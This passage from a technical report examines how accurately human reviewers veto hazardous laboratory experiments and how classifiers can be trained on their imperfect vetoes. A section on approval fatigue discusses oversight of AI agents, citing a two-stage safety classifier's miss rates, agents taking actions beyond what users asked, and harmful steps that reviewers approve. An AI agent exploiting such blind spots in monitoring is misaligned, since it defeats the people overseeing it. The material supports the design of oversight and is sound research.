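A false veto can make the laboratory more dangerous. The 1% cut-off assumes that no other experiment replaces a vetoed one, but chemists who can't use one reagent will often use another. If the substitute would give equally good data and has a 2% chance of being hazardous, the laboratory should block the original only if its hazard probability is above 2%. Blocking it at 1.5% increases the expected harm. This could easily happen when a harmless reagent has an alarming name and the familiar alternative is more toxic.

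People may also stop taking the constraint seriously. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Some had an automated aid that made 32 errors in 80 trials, either all false alarms or all misses. Students detected failures less well with the aid that gave false alarms (a sensitivity score of 2.04) than with the one that missed failures (2.61) or with no aid (3.03). Even when no alarm had sounded, students whose aid gave false alarms tracked the target less well than those with a perfect aid, which suggests that false alarms also made them trust the aid's silence less.

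The experiment had only about eight students per condition, and neither kind of error could hurt anyone. The students with the false-alarm-prone aid still responded to 93% of genuine alarms. But only 44% of their alarms were false, compared with 68% of the vetoes in the running example, and laboratory staff might have months to grow tired of false vetoes. If staff began overriding half of all vetoes without checking, the expected number of hazardous experiments that run would rise from 5 to 27.5, and many of these would be an indirect result of false vetoes.

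### Which facts decide

The answer depends mostly on how much damage a hazardous run does after the laboratory's other protections have acted. Suppose two laboratories have reviewers with the same error rates as in the running example. One tests coatings in small sealed wells, where half of the hazardous mixtures ruin a plate and each ruined plate loses three experiments. Its C_M is 1.5 lost experiments, so it would do better to ignore the vetoes. The other has a single one-litre reactor with people working nearby. One hazardous run in ten causes an incident, which the managers consider as bad as losing 2,000 experiments. Its C_M is 200 lost experiments, and even the approved experiments are too risky.

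Protective equipment can reverse the second result. Stenger and colleagues note that operators or automatic safety functions often abort robot experiments when they detect dangerous behaviour. If an automatic shutdown prevented 95% of the reactor's incidents, C_M would fall to about 10 plus the cost of the aborted runs. That is below the break-even point of 19, so false vetoes would cost more in total. But a temperature cut-out doesn't protect against a toxic leak, so the laboratory has to calculate C_M separately for each kind of hazard.

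Some laboratories can tolerate a fixed number of failures, perhaps because they have three spare reactor vessels. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (2020) presents an algorithm for this situation, which explores outside the known safe areas once it can learn nothing more inside them. The harm from a missed veto is small while several spares remain and grows large by the time the last vessel is in use.

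The laboratory also needs to know how common hazards are among its proposals, since the break-even ratio depends on p. It should find out whether its software repeats successful settings, because repetition multiplies the harm from a missed veto. It should also find out what chemists do after a veto. If they wait for a small-scale trial, a false veto delays the work by a few days. If they switch to a more dangerous substitute or learn to get around the review, the false veto can cause an accident. Managers who refuse to weigh injuries against lost experiments can instead set a maximum acceptable hazard probability and look for the best experiments below it.

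## How often do reviewers err in each direction, and how can that be measured and reduced?

To apply the break-even rule, a laboratory needs to replace the running example's 10% with its own reviewers' error rates. If those rates are too high, it also needs to know whether to make its reviewers stricter, inform them better or add more of them.

### Skill and readiness to veto

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. For a veto, the theory assumes that a reviewer forms an impression of how dangerous a proposal looks and vetoes it if the impression exceeds a personal threshold. Because some dangerous proposals look safer than some safe ones, no threshold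 avoids every error.

The standard version assumes that the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for safe proposals and one for hazardous ones. The distance between the centres, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the centres to the threshold, and it is positive for a reviewer who is reluctant to veto. Both follow from the false-veto rate a and the missed-veto rate b:

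d′ = z(1 − b) − z(a)

c = −½[z(1 − b) + z(a)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. When both error rates are 10%, d′ is 2.56 and c is 0.

If managers tell this reviewer to be stricter and missed vetoes fall to 1% while d′ stays the same, false vetoes rise to 41%, or 386 of the 950 safe proposals in the running example. If this reviewer instead becomes lenient enough to cut false vetoes to 1% at the same d′, 41% of the hazards will be missed. Getting both rates down to 5% requires a d′ of 3.29, and the reviewer would need better information or more skill to reach it.

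A reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should be lenient when hazards are rare. With 50 hazards in 1,000 proposals and a d′ of 2.56, the threshold that minimizes errors reduces them from 100 to about 30, but increases missed vetoes from 5 to 22.

### Rare targets

People searching images become more lenient when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 observers to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. The observers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rarest, each observer viewed 2,000 images, and the observers reported a tool in only 0.03% of the images without one.

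*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted towards "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations of the differences between people, with no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects and the team obtained usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

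Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe put the same cancers into mammographers' ordinary workload and into a set where cancers were common. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the mammographers missed 30% in the ordinary workload and 12% in the other set. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that trained screeners miss rare targets too.

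The miss rate depends on how rare each kind of target is, as well as on how common targets are overall. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A laboratory where 5% of proposals are hazardous might still see a particular incompatible pair of reagents only once a year.

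Some of these misses may come from boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter and asked after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about the task. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses. If that is right, telling reviewers to lower their threshold won't help much, because they don't apply a threshold when they aren't paying attention.

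Reviewing a proposal differs from searching an image. The chemist can see every setting on the form, and the danger usually lies in how they combine. The miss rates above are therefore poor estimates of b for a laboratory. But the effect of expectations probably carries over to proposal review, because Caruso and colleagues cite similar results for matching faces and spotting road hazards.

Feedback may make it worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. A chemist gets similar feedback from approvals, since nearly every approved experiment runs without incident. Without feedback, people sometimes err the other way. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which people sorting items one at a time widened a category to include milder cases as real examples became scarce. A reviewer who never hears how experiments turned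 out might likewise start vetoing experiments they would once have approved.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% approval rate doesn't show how often users erred. It could mean that 7% of the requests were bad and users caught every one, or that users refused 7% at random. Users can't have wrongly refused more than 7% of all requests, but the rate puts almost no limit on missed vetoes.

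Anthropic did measure the errors of the two-stage classifier that can now take over these approvals. The second stage reconsiders what the first blocks, which makes false alarms much rarer but raises misses to 17%. By the formula above, d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the second stage is more lenient and also discriminates better. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

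The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Each case was an action that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, so the sample leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. Anthropic considers the system better than skipping approvals altogether, but arguably worse than carefully checking every action.

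Other studies measure how often people approve actions they should have vetoed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually let through 40% of those 7. Neither long-term fatigue nor the rarity of bad actions explains the high rate, since participants made only 18 decisions and bad actions were common.

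Human reviewers of code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments, according to *Habituation at the Gate* (2026). The reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut back most on comments, which the paper considers more consistent with habit than with earned trust alone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on software practitioners, similarly warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A constraint classifier trained on such approvals would treat them as judgements that the experiment is safe.

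Asking for more approvals can therefore make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose a reviewer who reads all 1,000 proposals in the running example tires and misses 30% of the 50 hazards, or 15. Now suppose software passes on only the 200 most suspicious proposals, which include 48 of the hazards. If the reviewer stays alert enough to miss only 10% of those 48, about 7 hazardous experiments run, including the 2 that the software didn't pass on. Hazards would also make up 24% of what the reviewer sees, which should reduce the effect of rarity.

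*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't increase for more complex proposals. It also recommends rotating people between tasks and not letting anyone approve a proposal if they benefit from the result. In a laboratory, a chemist whose project needs the yield would therefore not be the one to approve the proposal.

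Most of this evidence comes from software, where a user may see hundreds of trivial requests in a session. A chemist who reads five proposals a day has less reason to tire, but a robot that proposes an experiment every few minutes could create the same conditions.

### Giving reviewers better information

Approval prompts often omit the facts that make an action dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files.

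In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much better information helps reviewers. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 actions proposed by an AI agent, half of them harmful. One group saw only a short description, while a second saw the exact command. A third also saw the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, plus a sentence explaining what the action would do in light of the earlier steps. The d′ and c values below were calculated from each group's pooled decisions using the earlier formulas.

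| What reviewers saw | Missed vetoes | False vetoes | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact command | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Same facts, with the consequence explained | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Reviewers with more information were better at telling acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, and they also vetoed more readily. If the less informed reviewers had only become stricter, reaching a false-veto rate of 14.2%, their missed-veto rate would have fallen from 55% to about 43%. The rest of the drop, to 24%, reflects better judgment.

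The benefit of the explanatory sentence is uncertain, because the difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance. The sentence also didn't help with harms that depended on several linked steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30. The better-informed groups took about twice as long per decision as the first, which would matter for a tired reviewer. Hossain and colleagues did not test what happens when harmful actions are rare.

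The equivalent for a flow reactor would be a form that shows what the previous run left in the tubing and how much heat the reaction should release. A chemist who sees only "pump solvent B at 90 °C" can't tell that solvent B will mix with leftover oxidant.

### A formula for when people press stop

Some models of human feedback include the supervisor's caution explicitly. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the probability of a person stopping a software agent in situation s is

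P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp(−α E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)]).

Here π is the agent's way of choosing actions, E is an average over what might happen next, and c(sₜ, aₜ) is the danger of the action t steps ahead (not the criterion c above). The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the supervisor looks. A danger 50 steps away keeps 36% of its weight when γ = 0.98 and almost none when γ = 0.7. The parameter α controls how cautious the supervisor is about the danger they foresee.

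For a single experiment with total expected danger C, the probability of a veto is 1 − exp(−αC). If reviewers currently miss a hazard 10% of the time, doubling α cuts that to 1%. The same change raises the false veto rate for a mildly risky but acceptable experiment from 10% to 19%. Under signal detection theory, the same reduction in misses raised the false veto rate to 41%. The increase in false vetoes therefore depends on which model fits the reviewers, so a laboratory should measure both error rates again after asking them to be stricter.

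The formula also implies that reviewers' accuracy can't be estimated from vetoes alone. Doubling α and halving every danger gives the same veto probabilities, so we need information from outside the archive to tell whether reviewers are cautious or the experiments are dangerous.

Poletti and colleagues showed 100 volunteers nine videos of a simulated robot, which collided with at most one hazard per video, and asked whether and when they would have stopped it. The team plotted results for four of the videos. In three of those, at least one of the γ values the team tried gave a stopping time close to the volunteers' median. This is some evidence that people stop a robot because of danger they foresee. But the paper compares only the timing of stops and doesn't report how often volunteers missed a necessary stop or made a false one, so it gives no estimate of a or b. The volunteers could also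 watch the robot approach a hazard, whereas a laboratory reviewer has to decide before anything moves.

### Evidence from laboratory review

Direct measurements of how often chemists approve hazardous experiments or veto safe ones are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from animal research, where committees review animal welfare and study quality. In *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) took 150 proposals that 50 committees had recently reviewed and had a different committee review each one. The two sets of approval decisions were statistically unrelated, and the second committee approved most of the proposals that the first had rejected.

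The second of these results is less damning than it sounds. In the running example, an independent second reviewer with 10% error rates would approve 90 of the 140 vetoed proposals, or 64%. That reviewer would still veto 36% of the proposals the first reviewer vetoed, compared with 10% of those the first approved. Completely unrelated decisions, by contrast, suggest that the committees were not detecting the same thing.

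Chemists are probably more reliable than this about runaway reactions, because the physics gives them something definite to agree on. Still, agreement on risk can be modest even for concrete actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports that people rating 125 actions by AI agents reached a kappa of 0.52, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

### Measuring errors with planted hazards

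A laboratory can measure its missed-veto rate by planting proposals it knows are hazardous and counting how many the reviewers approve. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners get immediate feedback when they spot a planted weapon, and must retrain if their monthly score falls too low (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

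The chance that reviewers catch all of n planted hazards in independent trials is (1 − b)ⁿ, by the same reasoning as for a series of clean runs. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If reviewers miss none of 300 plants, the upper limit on their miss rate is about 1%. If those plants cover ten kinds of hazard equally, the limit for each kind is 9.5%, because reviewers have seen only 30 examples of it. When reviewers do miss some, small tests are imprecise. Five misses in 50 trials are compatible with a true miss rate from about 3% to 22%, and 30 misses in 300 are compatible with a rate from about 7% to 14%.

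Planting many hazards can also make the measured miss rate too low, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Adding 300 hazards to the 1,000 proposals in the running example raises the hazardous share from 5% to 27%. Reviewers who resembled the mammographers might miss 12% of hazards in such a test and 30% in their daily work. Planting 10 hazards per 1,000 proposals barely changes the share, but planting 300 would then require 30,000 proposals.

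The result applies only to hazards like those planted. The test's designers can't include unknown dangers, so reviewers could catch every planted hazard and still share the designers' blind spots. Incidents at other laboratories are a good source of hazards to plant because local reviewers may not have thought of them. The designers should confirm each hazard from measurements or accident records, since a vote among reviewers would build their misconceptions into the test. The control software must also block every planted proposal, even if the reviewer approves it.

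To estimate the false-veto rate, a laboratory can disguise the details of experiments it has already run safely under close measurement and resubmit them to reviewers. It can also calculate an upper limit without resubmitting anything. If reviewers veto 14% of all proposals and at most 10% of proposals are hazardous, the false-veto rate can't exceed 14/90, or 15.6%, even if every veto is wrong.

All this takes effort, and a regulator might accept less. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A regulator can use a checklist to confirm that reviewers have had training and have a stop button, but needs experiments to find out whether they catch problems. Those experiments are expensive and may need repeating when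 the staff or software changes.

### Do planted hazards improve reviewers?

Planted targets can also make people better at finding real ones. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of images. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 students, adding planted targets with feedback raised detection of real targets from 68% to 76%, and false alarms didn't rise reliably.

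In another experiment, students searched for two different letters, and detection of a letter improved only if some of the planted examples contained it. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often. If a laboratory planted only thermal hazards, its reviewers might get no better at catching toxic gas.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reported less encouraging results. It compared planting targets, which raised the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%, with having two people check each image for the same total workload. In the more realistic experiment, planting increased both detections and false alarms, and sensitivity was about the same under both methods. Planting had mostly made participants readier to say "present". That could still be worthwhile where missed vetoes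 do far more harm than false ones, but a laboratory might get the same effect by asking reviewers to be stricter.

### Combining reviewers

Adding a second reviewer can lower one error rate while raising the other, depending on the veto rule. Suppose reviewers err independently, each vetoing a safe experiment with probability a and missing a hazard with probability b. If either of two reviewers can veto, the probability of missing a hazard falls to b², but the false-veto rate rises to 1 − (1 − a)². Under a two-out-of-three rule, the group misses a hazard if at least two reviewers do, which has probability 3b²(1 − b) + b³.

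| Rule, with a = b = 10% | Missed-veto rate | False-veto rate | Hazards approved, of 50 | Safe experiments vetoed, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% | 5 | 95 |
| Either of two can veto | 1% | 19% | 0.5 | 180.5 |
| Both must veto | 19% | 1% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Two of three must veto | 2.8% | 2.8% | 1.4 | 26.6 |

Under the bell-curve model, a single reviewer could reduce missed vetoes to 1% only by accepting 41% false vetoes. Two reviewers can reach the same 1% with 19% false vetoes because the second adds information. Anthropic's classifier resembles the rule that both reviewers must veto, since it blocks an action only if both stages flag it. As expected under that rule, its false vetoes fell and its missed vetoes rose.

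The two-out-of-three rule reduces both kinds of error, and it needs the third reviewer only when the first two disagree, which happens for 18% of proposals. Chen and Howe describe the same arrangement at a breast-screening service in Victoria, Australia. Letting either of two reviewers veto a proposal does less total harm than the two-out-of-three rule only if a hazardous run is worse than losing 171 experiments.

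### Blind spots that reviewers share

The figures in the table hold only if reviewers err independently. Suppose every reviewer misses the same 5% of hazards, perhaps those involving one solvent above 80 °C, and misses about 5.3% of the others at random. Each reviewer's missed-veto rate is still 10%. But the rate falls only to 5.3%, rather than 1%, if either of two reviewers can veto, and to 5.8%, rather than 2.8%, under the two-out-of-three rule.

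If all reviewers share a blind spot covering a fraction s of hazards, no rule for combining their decisions can bring the missed-veto rate below s unless it vetoes some experiments that every reviewer approved. For example, if the blind spot covers 5% of hazards, ten reviewers who can each veto an experiment would still miss that 5%. If each reviewer also wrongly vetoed 10% of safe experiments, independently of the others, together they would block 65% of the safe experiments.

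Visual search studies give mixed evidence on how often a second search misses the same target as the first. Chen and Howe cite an earlier finding that when one searcher misses a target, a partner tends to miss it too. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes showing people the same images twice. In one condition, they missed the target both times in 17.8% of images, more than chance predicts. In another, the figure was 4.8%, which is consistent with independent misses. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, note that errors in a simple letter search are largely random, so a second look should help.

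A chemist's lapse of attention is probably more like the random misses, and a colleague has a good chance of catching it. But a colleague probably shares any gap in what chemists learn, so the laboratory could choose a second reviewer with other training, such as a process-safety engineer. If the engineer recognised 60% of the hazards in the chemists' blind spot, the floor would fall from 5% to 2%. The engineer should decide before seeing the chemist's verdict, since a reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved a proposal may check it less carefully.

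## How can a classifier be trained on vetoes that are sometimes wrong?

Even well-chosen reviewers will put some wrong labels in the archive. If the laboratory knows the false-veto rate a and the missed-veto rate b, it can allow for these errors by moving the classifier's cut-off after training or by changing how much each label counts during training.

### Moving the cut-off

Under class-conditional noise, the veto probability q(x) that a classifier learns equals a + (1 − a − b)η(x), so a laboratory that wants to block experiments with a hazard probability above t should block when

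q(x) > a + (1 − a − b)t.

Suppose reviewers veto 10% of safe experiments and approve 10% of unsafe ones, and the laboratory wants to block any experiment with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. The right cut-off on q, the predicted probability of a veto, is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 10.8%. A 1% cut-off on q would block every experiment, because even a perfectly safe one has a 10% chance of being vetoed.

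In *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process*, Zhang, Lee and Agarwal (2021) extend this correction to any number of classes and any set of losses. They put the error rates in a matrix C and the losses for each decision in a matrix L. Ordinary training estimates the probability of each label, and the classifier then picks the decision with the lowest expected loss, using C⁻¹L instead of L. In their experiments, this did about as well as methods that change the training.

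The correction also magnifies errors in the estimate of q by a factor of 1/(1 − a − b). The factor is 1.25 when both error rates are 10% and 5 when both are 40%. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that the amount of data needed grows as C approaches a matrix with no inverse. With two classes, that happens as a + b approaches 1.

Low cut-offs require a lot of data even when reviewers are fairly reliable. In the example, reviewers veto a perfectly safe experiment 10% of the time and one with a 1% hazard probability 10.8% of the time. A laboratory needs about 5,600 decisions on similar experiments to measure a veto rate with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, half the gap between those two rates.

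It also needs a very precise value for the false-veto rate, a. If the laboratory assumes 10% but the true rate is 9%, its cut-off of 10.8% allows experiments with hazard probabilities up to 2.2%, rather than the intended 1%. If the true rate is 11%, the same cut-off blocks everything. The value of b matters much less at low cut-offs. If b is 30% instead of the assumed 10%, the actual cut-off on hazard probability rises only from 1% to 1.3%.

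### Changing the loss

Training usually looks for the model with the lowest total loss, where the loss is a penalty for predictions that don't match their labels. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace the usual loss with one that is correct on average despite the wrong labels. For a given prediction, let H be the loss if the experiment is hazardous and S the loss if it is safe. The corrected losses are

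loss for a veto = [(1 − a)H − bS] / (1 − a − b)

loss for an approval = [(1 − b)S − aH] / (1 − a − b).

With both error rates at 10%, a veto contributes 1.125H − 0.125S and an approval contributes 1.125S − 0.125H. A hazardous experiment receives a veto 90% of the time and an approval 10%. In the weighted average of the two contributions, the S terms cancel, leaving exactly H.

Suppose that, in the running example, each wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and each right one has 0. A classifier that allows everything disagrees with 140 vetoes and agrees with 860 approvals. Its corrected loss is 140 × 1.125 − 860 × 0.125 = 50, which is the number of hazards it lets through. A classifier that blocks exactly the 50 hazards disagrees with 100 labels, but its corrected loss is 100 × 1.125 − 900 × 0.125 = 0. The laboratory can therefore estimate how many errors each classifier really makes without knowing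 which labels are wrong.

These totals are averages over the reviewers' random errors. In a single archive of 1,000 decisions, the corrected loss has a standard deviation of about 12, which is large compared with the 50 hazards it contains.

The subtracted terms can also make a very flexible model fit the wrong labels. With the commonly used logistic loss, the corrected loss for a veto falls without limit as the model becomes more certain that the experiment is hazardous. A model that can memorise the archive can then lower its total loss indefinitely by reproducing every label, including the wrong ones. Natarajan and colleagues' guarantee depends on limiting the model's complexity.

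Their second method keeps the ordinary loss and changes only the relative weight of vetoes and approvals. For a cut-off of one half, disagreeing with an approval costs w and disagreeing with a veto costs 1 − w, where

w = (1 + a − b)/2.

This solves the earlier problem with the rigid classifier, which had to block or allow 50 hazardous and 30 safe proposals together. With a = 5% and b = 30%, it fitted the labels best by allowing all 80. Now w is 0.375. Blocking all 80 contradicts 43.5 approvals on average, for a weighted loss of 16.3, while allowing them contradicts 36.5 vetoes, for a weighted loss of 22.8. The classifier therefore blocks them, as it would with correct labels.

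Natarajan and colleagues report that their methods usually lost little accuracy when given incorrect error rates. However, they measured overall accuracy, using a cut-off of one half and equal true error rates. The formula for w depends only on the difference between a and b, so overstating both by the same amount has no effect. The same overstatement would affect a laboratory that uses a 1% cut-off.

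How well the methods tolerate noise depends on the problem. When two groups of points could be separated by a straight line, the corrected loss gave 98.5% accuracy even with 40% of the labels in each group wrong. On Heart, a medical dataset of 270 cases, accuracy was 83% with 20% of labels wrong and 57% with 40% wrong. Always predicting the more common class would have scored 56%.

### Weighting each label

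Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, give each label its own weight, which depends on how plausible the label is for that experiment:

weight of a veto = (q − a) / [(1 − a − b)q]

weight of an approval = (1 − q − b) / [(1 − a − b)(1 − q)].

The first weight equals η/q and the second equals (1 − η)/(1 − q). With both error rates at 10%, they take these values:

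| Hazard probability η | Veto probability q | Weight of a veto | Weight of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0 | 1.11 |
| 5% | 14% | 0.36 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 90% | 1.11 | 0 |

A veto on a perfectly safe experiment must be false, so it gets zero weight in training. The weights are never negative, which avoids the runaway loss described above and lets the method work with any loss function.

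The laboratory must estimate q before it can calculate the weights, and q can be hard to estimate. Liu and Tao found that a simple probabilistic classifier estimated it poorly. They preferred to compare the density of examples with a given label around a point with the density of all examples there. If the first model smooths over a small hazardous region and estimates q there as close to a, the correct vetoes in that region get weights close to zero. The second model then learns even less about the hazard than the first.

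### Estimating the error rates from the archive

A laboratory can measure a and b by planting known hazards and resubmitting known safe experiments. Liu and Tao propose a cheaper way that uses only the existing labels. Whatever the hazard probability, q can't be lower than a, and the approval probability 1 − q can't be lower than b. If some experiments are certainly safe and others certainly hazardous, then

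a = the lowest value of q, and b = the lowest value of 1 − q.

The second condition is a problem for laboratories that apply hard limits first, because those limits remove the most obvious hazards before a reviewer sees them. Suppose the most dangerous experiment left has a hazard probability of 60%. With both true error rates at 10%, reviewers would approve it 42% of the time, and the laboratory would conclude that they miss 42% of hazards.

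Taking a minimum also favours estimates that are too low by chance. Suppose a laboratory sorts 1,000 safe experiments into 50 groups of 20, and reviewers veto 10% of them at random. The chance that at least one group has no vetoes, which would make the estimate of a zero, is 99.8%. A model that pools more decisions would do better. Zhang and colleagues also found errors in two published methods for identifying the certain cases. Their own fix worked well in experiments, but they can't guarantee that it finds the right rates.

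Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If the veto probability in an archive ranges from 10% to 50%, one explanation is that a = 10%, b = 50% and the worst experiments are certain to be hazardous. Another is that a = b = 10% and the worst experiments have a hazard probability of 50%. Both give the same veto probabilities, so collecting more vetoes from the same reviewers cannot show which is right. But an experiment with an 18% chance of a veto has a 20% hazard probability under the first explanation and 10% under the second. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* gives a general method for constructing such pairs of explanations.

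Menon, Van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, also estimate the error rates from noisy labels alone. But a laboratory that only wants to decide which proposals a chemist should look at first can skip estimating these rates, because sorting proposals by veto probability already sorts them by hazard.

### Estimating the error rates from repeated reviews

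If several reviewers judge the same proposals independently, their disagreements provide evidence of how often each reviewer is wrong. Dawid and Skene published the classic method for using this evidence in 1979. It starts with a guess about whether each proposal is hazardous, such as the majority decision. It then estimates each reviewer's two error rates against that guess, uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each proposal is hazardous, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

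Estimating reviewers' error rates from their vetoes and approvals alone requires at least three reviewers. With three, there are seven unknowns: two error rates for each reviewer and the share of proposals that are hazardous. There are eight possible patterns of vetoes and approvals, and since their shares must add up to 100%, seven of those shares are independent. With two reviewers, there are five unknowns but only three independent shares.

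If three reviewers with 10% error rates judged the 1,000 proposals in the running example, the average results would be as follows.

| Vetoes out of three | Proposals | Of these, hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.4 | 97% |
| 2 | 37.8 | 32% |
| 1 | 232.2 | 0.6% |
| 0 | 692.6 | 0.01% |

The majority decision would label all the proposals in the second row hazardous, but two thirds of them are safe. Training on the estimated probabilities instead of the majority decisions preserves that information.

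The method requires reviewers' errors to be independent of one another, both among hazardous experiments and among safe ones. If all three reviewers share a blind spot covering 5% of hazards, as in the earlier example, they all approve those hazards, which then look like safe experiments. The method would then estimate a missed-veto rate of about 5% when the true rate is 10%.

Agrawal, Pukdee and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning from Weak Labelers as Constraints* that such independence assumptions are hard to check with experts. Their algorithm needs only an upper limit on how often each labeller is wrong. It looks for the simplest model that disagrees with each labeller no more often than that limit, alternating between adjusting its estimated labels to respect the limits and refitting the model to those labels.

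Limiting a model's overall error is attractive when a laboratory knows roughly how accurate its reviewers are, but it works poorly for rare hazards. A reviewer in the running example vetoes 14% of proposals. If the limit were 15%, a model that allowed everything would satisfy it and would also be the simplest model available. Separate limits for hazardous and safe experiments would make more sense.

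### The danger of discarding surprising labels

Many popular methods try to identify individual wrong labels and remove them. The survey *Deep Learning Classification With Noisy Labels* (2020) describes several. One, developed for face recognition, trains two neural networks and ignores the examples with the highest loss in both. Another reduces the weight of any example that is an outlier among its neighbours.

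Some methods for handling noisy labels treat a label as suspicious if the model assigns it a low probability, but a correct veto in a rarely visited hazardous region can also get a low probability. Suppose the model can't distinguish one hazardous proposal from 100 safe ones, and reviewers err 10% of the time. They will veto about ten of the safe proposals and probably the hazardous one. The model then estimates a veto probability of about 11% for all 101 proposals, so all 11 vetoes have the same high loss. A method that discards the highest-loss labels removes all 11, including the only correct veto, and leaves only approvals in that region.

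Each veto in this group has only about an 8% chance of being correct, so the method is usually right to discard one. But a laboratory with a 1% cut-off should block an experiment that has an 8% chance of being hazardous. Discarding labels that are probably wrong makes sense when both errors are equally bad, but much less sense when one missed hazard is as bad as 99 lost experiments. Discarding them also invalidates the earlier corrections, because a and b no longer describe the labels that remain.

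Discarding a surprising approval is less risky than discarding a surprising veto. If reviewers have vetoed nearly every similar proposal, an approval may well be a missed veto, and removing it makes the classifier more cautious. It is better to review surprising vetoes a second time than to delete them.

### Capping the share of hazards that pass

The corrections so far assume that the laboratory has chosen a cut-off on hazard probability, perhaps by weighing how harmful each type of error is. In Neyman–Pearson classification, the laboratory instead caps the share of hazardous experiments that the classifier may pass, for example at 5%, and the classifier then blocks as few safe experiments as possible within that cap.

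With correct labels, the laboratory can enforce the cap by setting aside some known hazards and scoring them with the trained classifier. Suppose higher scores mean safer experiments and the classifier allows any experiment that scores above a cut-off. If the cut-off equals the highest score among n held-out hazards, the chance that more than 5% of all hazards would score above it is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% once n reaches 59. A 1% cap with the same confidence needs 299 hazards. With more hazards than the minimum, the laboratory can choose a lower cut-off and block fewer safe experiments.

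If the held-out hazards are labelled by vetoes and some of those vetoes are false, the cap makes the classifier too cautious, as in a bell-curve example from Yao and colleagues. In that example, the scores of hazardous experiments centre on 0 and those of safe ones on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off of 1.645 passes 5% of the hazardous experiments and blocks 36% of the safe ones.

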